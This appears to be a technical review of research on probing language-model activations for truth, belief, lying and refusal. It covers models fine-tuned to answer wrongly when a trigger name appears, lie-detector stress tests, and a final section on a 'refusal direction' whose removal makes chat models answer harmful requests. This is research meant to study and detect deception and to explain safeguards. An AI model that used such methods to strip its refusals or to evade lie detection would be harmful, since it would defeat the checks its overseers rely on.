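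Many properties other than truth are consistent under negation, such as being believed by most Westerners, an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result, which Schouten and colleagues summarise as showing that for any CCS readout, there is an arbitrary readout with the same loss. A readout can achieve zero loss using any yes-or-no property, such as whether the statement mentions a city, by giving 1 to the affirmed version and 0 to the denied one when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues also found that label-free methods missed the truth when some other feature was more salient.

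Training without labels therefore avoids the annotators' mistakes, but it also removes the evidence that could distinguish truth from other consistent properties. The 2025 and 2026 experiments described below use labels again.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated truth from output by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which made 96 "quirky" models. On the addition dataset, for example, the models learned to accept a sum when the prompt contained Bob only if the sum's first digit was one too high.

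The researchers fitted readouts on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output coincide, and tested them on Bob's. They reported how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a readout recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a readout trained and tested on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a readout trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and scored against the correct answers. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of affirmed and denied answers, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, an AUROC of about 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

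CCS recovered 54% in the harder test, but only 15% when it was trained on all the prompts, including Bob's. Readouts from middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those from later layers were less predictable. This fits Jayabahu's result, in which a readout at the final layer of a model trained to lie ranked falsehoods above truths almost every time.

A readout's scores can also help detect untruthful answers without supplying the right ones. Mallen and colleagues recorded the normal pattern of scores across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores on new prompts departed from it. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although the detector had seen no examples of untruthful behaviour.

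The experiment separates truth from the model's current output, but not from the answer the same model learned to give as Alice. It also doesn't test for a human simulator, because the training labels were correct and there were no mistaken human opinions to learn.

### When models retract their mistakes

In the quirky models, readouts trained on correct labels tended to match the truth when the model's verdict was wrong. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied mistakes that nobody had trained the model to make, and found that readouts matched the model's verdict instead.

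The researchers asked models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City or a child of a particular celebrity's parent. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the question about New York, they would ask it in a separate conversation where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such questions contradicted it, which showed that the model knew enough to catch the mistake. Then they returned to the original question, supplied the answer and let the model continue. They counted the continuation as a retraction if the model acknowledged that the answer did not fit the question. Another model classified the continuations and agreed with human readers on 77 of 80.

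The 7B and 8B models rarely retracted their wrong answers. On the birthplace questions, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 25.8% of them, Olmo2-7B 13.2% and Qwen2.5-7B 11.2%. None of these models exceeded 14.8% on the celebrity questions. Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53.0% on the birthplace questions.

Either the models registered the error and did not mention it, or they took the wrong answer to be right when they gave it. To find out which, Yang and Jia fitted linear readouts at the end of the answer, using 2,400 right and wrong answers from three outside question sets. They then applied these readouts unchanged to the models' own answers. The readouts were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but much better at separating answers the model would retract from those it would let stand. Lower scores were associated with retraction in all three smaller models and, somewhat more weakly, in the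 70B model. Yang and Jia conclude that the readout follows the model's momentary belief, which can contradict what the same model says when asked separately.

This compares one readout's success on two targets. It doesn't test whether the readout predicts retraction better than the dataset label does. Llama's results on birthplaces imply that it retracted 155 of 601 wrong answers and 17 of 601 right ones. The label therefore matches Llama's decision on 61% of items and predicts retraction with an AUROC of 0.73, which a readout would have to exceed. Testing only on the wrong answers would be cleaner, because the label's AUROC would then be 0.5.

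Yang and Jia compared the readout with three measures of the model's uncertainty. These predicted retraction barely better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.505 to 0.533, so the readout measured more than uncertainty.

Steering experiments support a causal link between these activations and retraction. Yang and Jia shifted Llama's activations at the end of the answer along the difference between its average activations for right and wrong answers in the outside data. Shifting them towards "wrong" made the model retract 93% of its wrong answers about birthplaces, but also 87% of its right ones. Shifting them towards "right" reduced retractions of wrong answers to under 1%. Part of this effect arose because a shift towards "right" made the model more likely to stop after the name. They therefore added the word "is" after the answer to keep the model writing. The model then retracted 57% of wrong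 answers without steering, 97% with a shift towards "wrong" and 32% with a shift towards "right".

The source of the training labels mattered less than one might expect. Yang and Jia also fitted a steering direction to self-labels taken from Llama's own record of retractions. It raised retraction of wrong answers to 73% on birthplaces and 66% on celebrities, compared with 93% and 77% for the direction fitted to outside data. The self-labelled data contained few retractions, though, and the direction reproduced a quirk of their wording. Over half of the retractions it produced on birthplaces continued the answer with something like "'s friend".

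Llama's activations also contained information about correctness that the outside readout missed. A probe trained on Llama's own right and wrong answers judged correctness with 81.9% accuracy on similar questions. The argument for calling the outside readout's signal the model's belief therefore depends on the signal's link to behaviour. After Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to state whether its answers were correct, it retracted 85% of its wrong answers about birthplaces, and the original readout tracked correctness better than before, without being refitted.

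### Statements the model knows nothing about

A model may also have no judgment about a statement that a dataset labels true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo." The statement is false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training has no basis for calling it true or false. Training a readout on dataset labels assumes that the model would sort statements the way the dataset does. They argue that where it wouldn't, the readout captures the researchers' labelling choices.

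They propose three classes of statement. Let K be everything the model has retained from training. A statement is true for the model if its probability given K reaches some threshold, and false if the probability of its negation does. If neither probability reaches the threshold, the statement is *neither*.

Their method, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), finds informative tokens instead of always using the last one. To build the "true" classifier, it first looks for the tokens in true statements that differ most from everything in the other statements. It keeps the highest-scoring ones only if they come from the part of the sentence that determines whether it is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." It then trains a linear classifier on single tokens, with those as the positive examples. It builds classifiers for "false" and "neither" the same way, then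 combines all three. Calibration turns the scores into a set of labels that contains the dataset's label with at least a chosen probability. The set can hold several labels if the classifier is uncertain, or none if the statement is too unusual for any class.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They used invented names in statements for the "neither" class, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Readouts built only for true and false often confidently classified these statements as one or the other, even with a calibration step that allowed them to abstain. sAwMIL generalised best to new subjects. Steering along its "true" direction also had a larger effect specific to the correct answer (0.439 on a standardised scale) than steering along a plain difference of means (0.155).

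The method accounts for a model's missing knowledge but not for its mistaken judgments. Its true and false labels still come from databases of places, drugs and words, and readouts are scored by how well they agree with those labels. If a model had learned that Bissau was in Congo, a readout that correctly reported this would be scored as wrong. The "neither" classifier might also have learned to recognise unfamiliar names, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented examples need further validation.

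### Four criteria for belief

Because agreement with labels cannot identify a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein ask for four things, each a matter of degree.

*Accuracy* means being right on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer. Most of a model's beliefs should be true if they are to explain its success. But on these questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In the two philosophers' earlier work, readouts that had scored over 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when the data included negated sentences.

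*Coherence* means giving consistent answers to rewordings, negations and combinations of statements. A researcher can test it without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation should not rate "even" and "odd" as both likely. When coherence is the only criterion, as in CCS, too many properties other than truth also satisfy it. *Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the activations works across subjects. Without it, nobody could trust a readout on questions that lack labels.

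*Use* means that the model draws on the representation when it produces its output, as we would expect it to draw on a belief. This is hard to test because the expected effect depends on the model's aims. A model trying to inform and a model trying to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four with linear readouts. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the readouts' directions reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and training on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They take these results to support attributing beliefs to language models on some philosophical accounts.

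A direction that meets one criterion may fail another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), readouts of Llama-3.3-70B trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical facts or ethical conduct, worked well on the other four. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, where the model had abandoned its original choice to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Training on all the kinds of data together produced high scores on every kind, so some direction met the uniformity criterion. However, steering along this shared direction slightly worsened the model's answers, whereas steering along domain-specific directions raised its confidence in correct ones.

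The failure on sycophancy is ambiguous. Ying and colleagues treat the model's original choice as its true belief and the changed answer as a lie. But a model told that the user has a doctorate in mathematics might have revised its assessment, and a readout that tracked the revised assessment would score badly against their labels.

### Role-play

A model playing Aristotle will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examined whether the model's internal states change along with its answers. The study used 15 historical personas, ten named figures and five general types. For each, it compared false statements that the character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. One statement Darwin would have believed was "The luminiferous aether transmits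 light waves."

The readout was a logistic regression trained on plain true and false statements, with scores rescaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The researchers induced the personas by prompting, giving examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, and Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of the character and on its self-descriptions. For comparison, they included models with *emergent misalignment*, which become broadly harmful after narrow training, here on bad medical advice.

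Prompting alone made Llama-3.3-70B identify as the character in every test, but it hardly changed how the readout scored the character's false beliefs. The other results for this model were:

| Training | Rise in readout score | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
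| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different falsehoods, and its readout score includes only those that deny or endorse historical atrocities. Even so, the order by behaviour differs from the order by readout. Open Character Training made the model defend false claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, but shifted the readout less than half as much.

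The challenge was always the same reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models fine-tuned on in-character answers usually backed down, often without dropping the character. They defended statements with higher readout scores more often, from about 7% of the time for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one above. The readout therefore weakly predicted the verdicts within a persona, with a correlation of only 0.21.

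Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says far more than what it represents as true. On this evidence, a model's in-character statements are a poor guide to its judgment, even when it makes them consistently.

### Plausibility, likelihood and recall

Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their readout may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and their scores give this some support. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning on in-character answers, but the training had added only 0.05. Apparently these beliefs already scored well above an average falsehood before any role-play began, as one would expect if the readout responds to claims that sound plausible or that many old texts assert. However, a readout trained to separate what the characters believed from what they rejected was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth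 readout, so the two were not measuring the same thing.

The retraction study is open to a similar objection. All its wrong answers came from the models, but many of the right ones came from the answer key, because the models rarely got these questions right. Models are likely to assign high probability to their own answers. A readout that tracked probability would then favour the wrong answers, and would seem to show that the models believed them.

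Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested such alternatives directly. They separated likelihood from truth by filling the prompt with wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, which made a false answer the more likely continuation. They separated a persona's belief from truth by describing someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not mention it. To separate obedience from truth, they asked for answers in square brackets and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. Each of the eight earlier readouts they examined failed at least one test.

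They also collected 8,916 answers from three models, given either as the default assistant or as characters such as a flat-earther. Many readouts failed to flag the characters' falsehoods, particularly when the true and false answers both appeared under the character's prompt. In the usual arrangement, only the character gives false answers, so a readout can succeed by detecting the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues also point out that Sturgeon and colleagues placed their false statements in the user's turn, which leaves open whether the model would have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the model's turn did not significantly change their results.

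Schouten and colleagues found that placing relevant sentences before a claim changed the readouts' scores, as it should, but that unrelated sentences often changed them too.

The readouts may instead register recall, meaning whether the statement matches something the model has retrieved. Ying and colleagues found that readouts trained on empirical facts also worked on fiction, where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true. That suggests the readouts track agreement with remembered text as much as an assessment of the world, although they also worked on logical inferences. Recall could also explain the retraction results. Llama could state a politician's birthplace when asked, but might not have retrieved it while naming the politician. When Yang and Jia steered it towards "wrong", it more often went on to mention details such as the birthplace, which gave it information it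 could use to correct its answer.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new readout on elementary facts. To separate truth from obedience, they added answers that conflicted with an instruction. The readout passed all three of their tests and had the best overall results. It is meant to track what the default assistant believes, but the researchers discarded every question on which the assistant's answer differed from the truth. The assistant's belief matched the truth on all the remaining questions, so the readout could be tracking either.

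## Judging and answering: readouts fitted to the model's own verdicts

Researchers can also fit a readout to the model's own verdicts, so that dataset labels play no part in its training. But a verdict is an imperfect record of a judgment, because the model has to express the judgment in whatever form the prompt requests. Suppose a model has answered a trivia question and judges its answer to be correct. A researcher could ask for its verdict in three ways:

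| Instruction | Verdict that fits the judgment |
|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | Yes |
| Is the answer incorrect? | No |
| Is the answer correct? Say "No" if it is and "Yes" if it isn't. | No |

A model that says "yes" all three times has contradicted itself. The verdicts alone don't show whether it judged the answer differently each time or made the same judgment and then chose the wrong word.

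### Choosing an answer and finding its symbol

In multiple-choice questions, researchers can separate choosing an answer from naming its letter by shuffling the letters without moving the answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls the ability to match an answer to its letter *symbol binding*. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained readouts on science questions to predict which of four options Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B would choose. They then reassigned the letters at random and applied the same readouts. In the middle layers, just after the last option, the readouts still identified the chosen option's position but not its new letter. In the late layers, at the end of the prompt, they identified the letter but not the position.

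Wong and colleagues also copied the part of the activation that the readout uses from one prompt into another. Copying it just after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, but copying it at the final token before the answer had a large effect. The early signal therefore shows which option the model favors at that point, but doesn't directly control the letter it gives. The study describes its training labels sometimes as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model selects, so it doesn't establish which of these the readouts match when the model is wrong.

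The late step also appears when the answer options have unusual letters. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), some prompts labelled the options Q, Z, R and X. Two of the models, Olmo 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, sometimes favoured A, B, C or D at first and switched to the prompt's letters only in later layers.

Ratings and yes-or-no verdicts may also share a first step. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced which components of a model most affected its ratings and which most affected its yes-or-no or category verdicts on the same items. They treated the components that appeared in both groups as a shared evaluator and the rest as specific to one format. In their example of the formats disagreeing, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a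 lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

To test this, Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared components' activations on a prompt that led to a top rating, then inserted them into a prompt that would normally lead to a negative verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made the verdict positive on at least 99% of pairs in three of five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so on 96.8% of pairs in a sentence-similarity task but only 0.7% in an entailment task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figure for entailment was 4.2%. They attribute these failures to the parts of the model that produce the answer, but acknowledge that the supposedly shared activations might depend on the format. The evidence for a common evaluator is therefore strong in Qwen2.5-7B and mixed in the others.

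### Negation inside a statement

A readout can fail under negation even when nobody asks the model for a verdict. Readouts trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" often do badly on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. They approximated the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

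A difference-of-means readout trained only on affirmative statements is w = 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones is then

w · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

This has the same form as Lu's result for readouts trained where verdict and label agree. If t_G and t_P are equally long, the readout cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones above the true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements solves the problem because t_P cancels out. In Llama-3-8B, a classifier built on t_G reached an average accuracy of 93.9% on topics left out of training. It also distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 truthful replies in role-play scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

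Bürger and colleagues used only layer 12 of that model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%, and a readout trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards. At layer 12, the two directions explained about 33% each. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the readout worked on negated statements. The two-direction picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing rather than its settled representation of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a readout works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of readout.

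Adding "not" to a statement changes what would make it true, and the readouts failed on such statements in early layers but recovered in later ones. Negating the question about a proposed answer leaves the answer unchanged, and in this case the readouts worked halfway through the network but failed near the end, where the model prepares its reply.

### Removing what changes with the instruction

The correction introduced earlier, w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w, is meant to remove this late failure. The columns of E are the directions in which activations for the same item differ most between instructions. Before finding these directions, Jang and colleagues subtract the average difference, because a shift shared by all items moves their scores equally and cannot change the AUROC. They then keep only the directions, typically eight, that come out nearly the same in two halves of the data.

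To see why this can work, suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first records whether the model judges an answer correct, and the second records whether the model is about to output "yes" or "no".

| Judgment | Activation, ordinary question | Activation, negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Incorrect | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

The readout fitted to the ordinary question is w = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It gives the two answers scores of 10 and −10 on the ordinary question, but −6 and 6 on the negated one, so the ranking reverses. The differences between the instructions are (0, 4) and (0, −4). They average to zero and lie along the second axis, so E = (0, 1)ᵀ and w′ = (2, 0). The corrected scores are 2 and −2 under both questions.

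If the model ignored the negation, its activations would be the same for both questions. The original readout would then keep working, while the model's verdicts would be wrong.

Jang and colleagues call the removed directions the *expression subspace*, and they call what the corrected readout measures the *isolated judgment*. They found the subspace without benchmark labels, using five answer formats on questions about correctness and pairs of ordinary and negated questions about entailment and safety. They kept the negated correctness question for testing, along with instructions under which "No", "False" or "0" meant correct. About half of the original readout's squared length lay in the subspace, whereas eight random directions in the 4,096-dimensional space would contain about 0.2% of it on average.

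### Recovery under new instructions

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B. Each model answered about 800 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). It then judged whether its own answers were correct. Jang and colleagues excluded two combinations of model and benchmark that had fewer than 100 wrong answers, which left 14. These are the average AUROCs against the benchmark labels:

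| Instruction | Original readout | Corrected readout | Readout refitted to the instruction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.788 |
| Negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| "False" means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| "0" means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

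The verdict column measures how far the model's output favours one answer over the other (its margin), not just the final yes or no.

The corrected readout came close to one refitted with labels under each new instruction. It also worked on the other two kinds of judgment, entailment (tested on ANLI) and the safety of responses (tested on BeaverTails). Under negation, the correction raised the entailment score from 0.504 to 0.827 and the safety score from 0.480 to 0.891.

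Removing random directions made no difference, and neither did removing the directions that best revealed which instruction the model had received. However, a simpler method that used labelled answers from both the A/B format and its reversal scored 0.794 on the negated correctness question, nearly as high as the correction. The correction's main advantage is that it doesn't need labels for a second format.

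Larger models had the same problem. In Qwen2.5-32B, negation lowered the original readout's score from 0.80 to 0.42, and the correction brought it within 0.007 of a refitted readout's score. The drop was much smaller in OLMo-2-7B, at 0.014 on TriviaQA and 0.030 on MMLU.

The results on TriviaQA show where the verdicts and the readouts went wrong:

| Model | Verdict, ordinary question | Verdict, negated question | Original readout, negated question | Corrected readout, negated question |
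|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.174 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.832 | 0.798 | 0.726 | 0.841 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.829 | 0.707 | 0.623 | 0.794 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.838 | 0.432 | 0.684 | 0.835 |

Qwen2.5-14B handled the negation almost perfectly, but its readout nearly reversed, while Qwen2.5-7B handled it badly and its readout's score fell much less. The two-dimensional example predicts this pattern for a readout that partly tracks the coming word. Across all 14 combinations, the original readout's score tended to fall more when the model gave the right word more often under negation (a Spearman correlation of 0.62). A model can therefore give good verdicts even when an uncorrected readout scores low.

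### Predicting the model's own verdicts

Jang and colleagues also fitted readouts to the models' own yes-or-no verdicts on the ordinary question. This comes closest to the comparison between labels and internal states. One of the 14 combinations, Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, had no usable division into "yes" and "no". The medians over the other 13 are:

| Comparison | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Verdict margin against the benchmark label, ordinary question | 0.829 |
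| Readout against the verdict, ordinary question | 0.996 |
| Original readout on the negated question, against the ordinary verdict | 0.354 |
| Corrected readout on the negated question, against the ordinary verdict | 0.924 |

The 0.996 is unsurprising, because activations at that position in the final layer determine the verdict. The 0.924 is more informative, because the readout used activations from the negated question to predict the model's reply to the ordinary one. This readout scored higher than the corresponding figure for margin and label in each of the 13 combinations.

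This favours the readout, but it isn't a direct test against the label baseline. The first row measures how well the model's margin separates right answers from wrong ones, while a label baseline would measure how well the label predicts the yes-or-no verdict. Calculating one from the other requires knowing how often the model said "yes" to right answers and to wrong ones. Jang and colleagues don't report a plain agreement rate or results for items where the ordinary verdict and the benchmark label differed.

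The AUROC of 0.953 mentioned earlier comes from a different set of items, those where the model's ordinary and negated verdicts expressed opposite judgments. A model contradicts itself in this way only if it answers both questions with the same word, "yes" or "no". A readout that only detected which word the model was about to say would therefore also predict the ordinary verdict on these items.

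Such a readout would fail on the remaining items, where consistent verdicts require opposite words, so the best evidence against it comes from models that mostly answered consistently. Qwen2.5-14B gave consistent verdicts on 79% of TriviaQA items. On that dataset, the original readout predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.085, apparently because it followed the word, while the corrected readout scored 0.933. On GSM8K, where the same model was consistent on 90% of items, the corrected readout scored 0.973.

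The result for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge is less convincing. The model contradicted itself on 78% of items, and the corrected readout's AUROC was 0.967 on those but only 0.762 overall, so the readout may still have been partly following the word.

### Where judgment and expression separate

Results for the two questions begin to differ in the second half of the network. Three quarters of the way through the layers, negation lowered the original readout's score from 0.818 to 0.756, while the corrected readout still scored 0.818.

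To test whether the model encoded the instruction late, Jang and colleagues put the answer format before the question. A classifier could then identify the format with an AUROC of 0.99 before the model produced any of its reply, so information about the instruction was present before the interference with the readout appeared.

Steering experiments also point to a late change. In the experiment described earlier, adding the readout's direction three quarters of the way through the layers favoured the answer meaning "correct" by 1.30 logits when that answer was "A" and by 0.46 when it was "B". If this effect is the sum of a push towards "correct" and a push towards the letter A, the push towards "correct" is (1.30 + 0.46)/2 = 0.88 and the push towards A is (1.30 − 0.46)/2 = 0.42. Halfway through the layers, the effects were 0.61 for "A" and 0.49 for "B", which gives 0.55 for "correct" and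 only 0.06 for the letter. Nine tenths of the way through, steering worked against "correct" when "B" stood for it (−0.16). Steering with this kind of readout thus seems to act more on the judgment midway through the network and more on the letter near the end.

The effect on actual verdicts was modest. Changing the steering from one unit against the direction to one unit along it raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points when the model answered yes or no, 4.3 when "A" meant correct, and 2.7 when "B" did. The researchers steered with the original readout, so these results don't show that the corrected direction influences verdicts. The researchers leave separate interventions on judgment and expression to future work.

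### Whether the first verdict is the judgment

Calling the recovered assessment "the judgment" gives a special status to the ordinary question, "Is the answer correct?" The researchers fitted the readout to replies to that question and found that it still predicted those replies when the question changed. That doesn't show that the replies to "Is the answer incorrect?" were the faulty ones. A fairer test would also fit a readout to the replies to the negated question, apply the same correction, and check which verdicts it predicts on the ordinary question.

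Some evidence favours the ordinary verdict, which agreed better with the benchmark labels (0.788 compared with 0.665). The correction also worked almost as well when Jang and colleagues estimated the subspace only from pairs on which the model gave the same judgment both times. Its median AUROC under the negated correctness question was 0.784 instead of 0.805, so the subspace did not come mainly from items on which the model might have changed its judgment.

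Other work shows that models often fail to apply a negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after they had answered the ordinary version correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time. Across the open models, a model was more likely to repeat its original answer when it had been more confident in it. These were open-ended questions rather than requests for a verdict, but the same failure would make a model say "yes" both when asked whether a statement is correct and when asked whether it is incorrect.

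This explanation supports treating the negated verdict as the mistake, but it also weakens the case for a hidden judgment. A model that overlooked the negation would have answered the ordinary question twice, with similar activations both times. A readout that predicted the first verdict from the second set of activations would then not be evidence of a conflict between the model's judgment and its intended answer. Cases where a model applied the negation correctly are better evidence that judgment and answer are distinct, because the readout has to give the same result while the answer word changes.

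The ordinary verdict can also differ from the model's judgment. A model with a habit of saying "yes" may say it regardless of how it assesses the answer, as Huang's measurements of word preferences suggest, and a readout fitted to those verdicts could learn the habit. Removing what varies between instructions wouldn't help if the habit left the same trace under all of them. A signal that persists across instructions could be the model's assessment, the plausibility of the answer or some other property of the item.

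It is also unclear whether a judgment exists before someone asks for it. Poulis and colleagues compared readouts trained on bare statements with readouts trained on the same statements followed by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two readout directions were almost perpendicular in early and middle layers, while differently worded requests for an evaluation produced closely aligned directions. Asking for a verdict may therefore change how the model represents the answer, as well as prompt it to report an existing assessment. Jang and colleagues' readouts were already informative before the question and improved after it, which is consistent with both effects.

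Jang and colleagues claim only to have separated judgment from expression in the activations, and say they have not shown how the model computes either. They tested only binary judgments, with verdicts given as single tokens or short sentences, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They propose testing open-ended judgments and longer answers next. A model that reasons before it answers can revise its assessment as it reasons, so there may be no single ordinary verdict to recover.

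## Harmful requests: the label, the judgment and the decision to refuse

"Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination" is a harmless request, and its dataset label is "harmless". When Mishra and colleagues sent it to Qwen3-8B, the model declined, then offered a plan to overcome procrastination. The refusal is the model's verdict, but it doesn't show how the model judged the request. The model may have judged it harmful, or judged it harmless and refused because of the word "assassinate".

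When researchers ask a model whether a statement is true, its verdict and the dataset label are answers to the same question. A refusal, however, is a decision about what to do, so a model can judge a request harmful and comply, or judge it harmless and refuse, without contradicting itself. A readout meant to detect harm could therefore be tracking the dataset label, the model's judgment or its decision to refuse.

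### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed a direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They removed this direction at every layer and token position while the model ran. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now refused fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions.

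The name "refusal direction" comes from these effects, not from the labels. Later papers that follow the method contrast different classes. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts harmful instructions with harmless ones, while *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) contrasts requests that the model refused with requests it answered. Some versions combine the two by keeping only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so the dataset label and the self-label match on every training item.

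Filtering by behaviour makes little difference on ordinary requests. As before, y is +1 for a harmful request, v is +1 for a refused one, a is the direction for harm and b is the direction for refusal. With filtering, the difference of means is 2a + 2b. Without it, the result depends on how often the model refuses. The 15 models that Mishra and colleagues tested refused a median of 94% of ordinary harmful requests and 1% of ordinary harmless ones. At those rates, v averages +0.88 over the harmful requests and −0.98 over the harmless ones, so the difference of means is 2a + 1.86b. Either way, the direction mixes harm and refusal almost equally. Comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmful requests gives 2b, because the harm label is constant.

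There may also be several refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several that work independently under intervention. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes one direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along the different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a core of features common to all refusals, with further features that shape the style of each kind. Because models also refuse requests that are unclear or beyond their abilities, a self-label that counts every refusal includes some that are not verdicts on harm.

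### Harm at the end of the request, refusal before the reply

Chat models receive each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the request to mark where it ends and the reply begins. Activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template can both reflect the whole request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared these two positions in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

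At each position, they recorded where two groups of requests lay in activation space: harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They then checked which group the exceptions resembled:

| Exception | Nearer group at the end of the request | Nearer group just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
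| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

These exceptions are disagreement items. At the end of the request, the activations matched the label, but just before the reply they matched the verdict. Zhao and colleagues note that the model may sometimes misjudge harm, in which case the activations before the reply could reflect a mistaken judgment instead of a separate decision.

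They used steering to distinguish the two. Adding either the harmfulness direction from the end of the request or the refusal direction from just before the reply made models refuse harmless requests. The researchers then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

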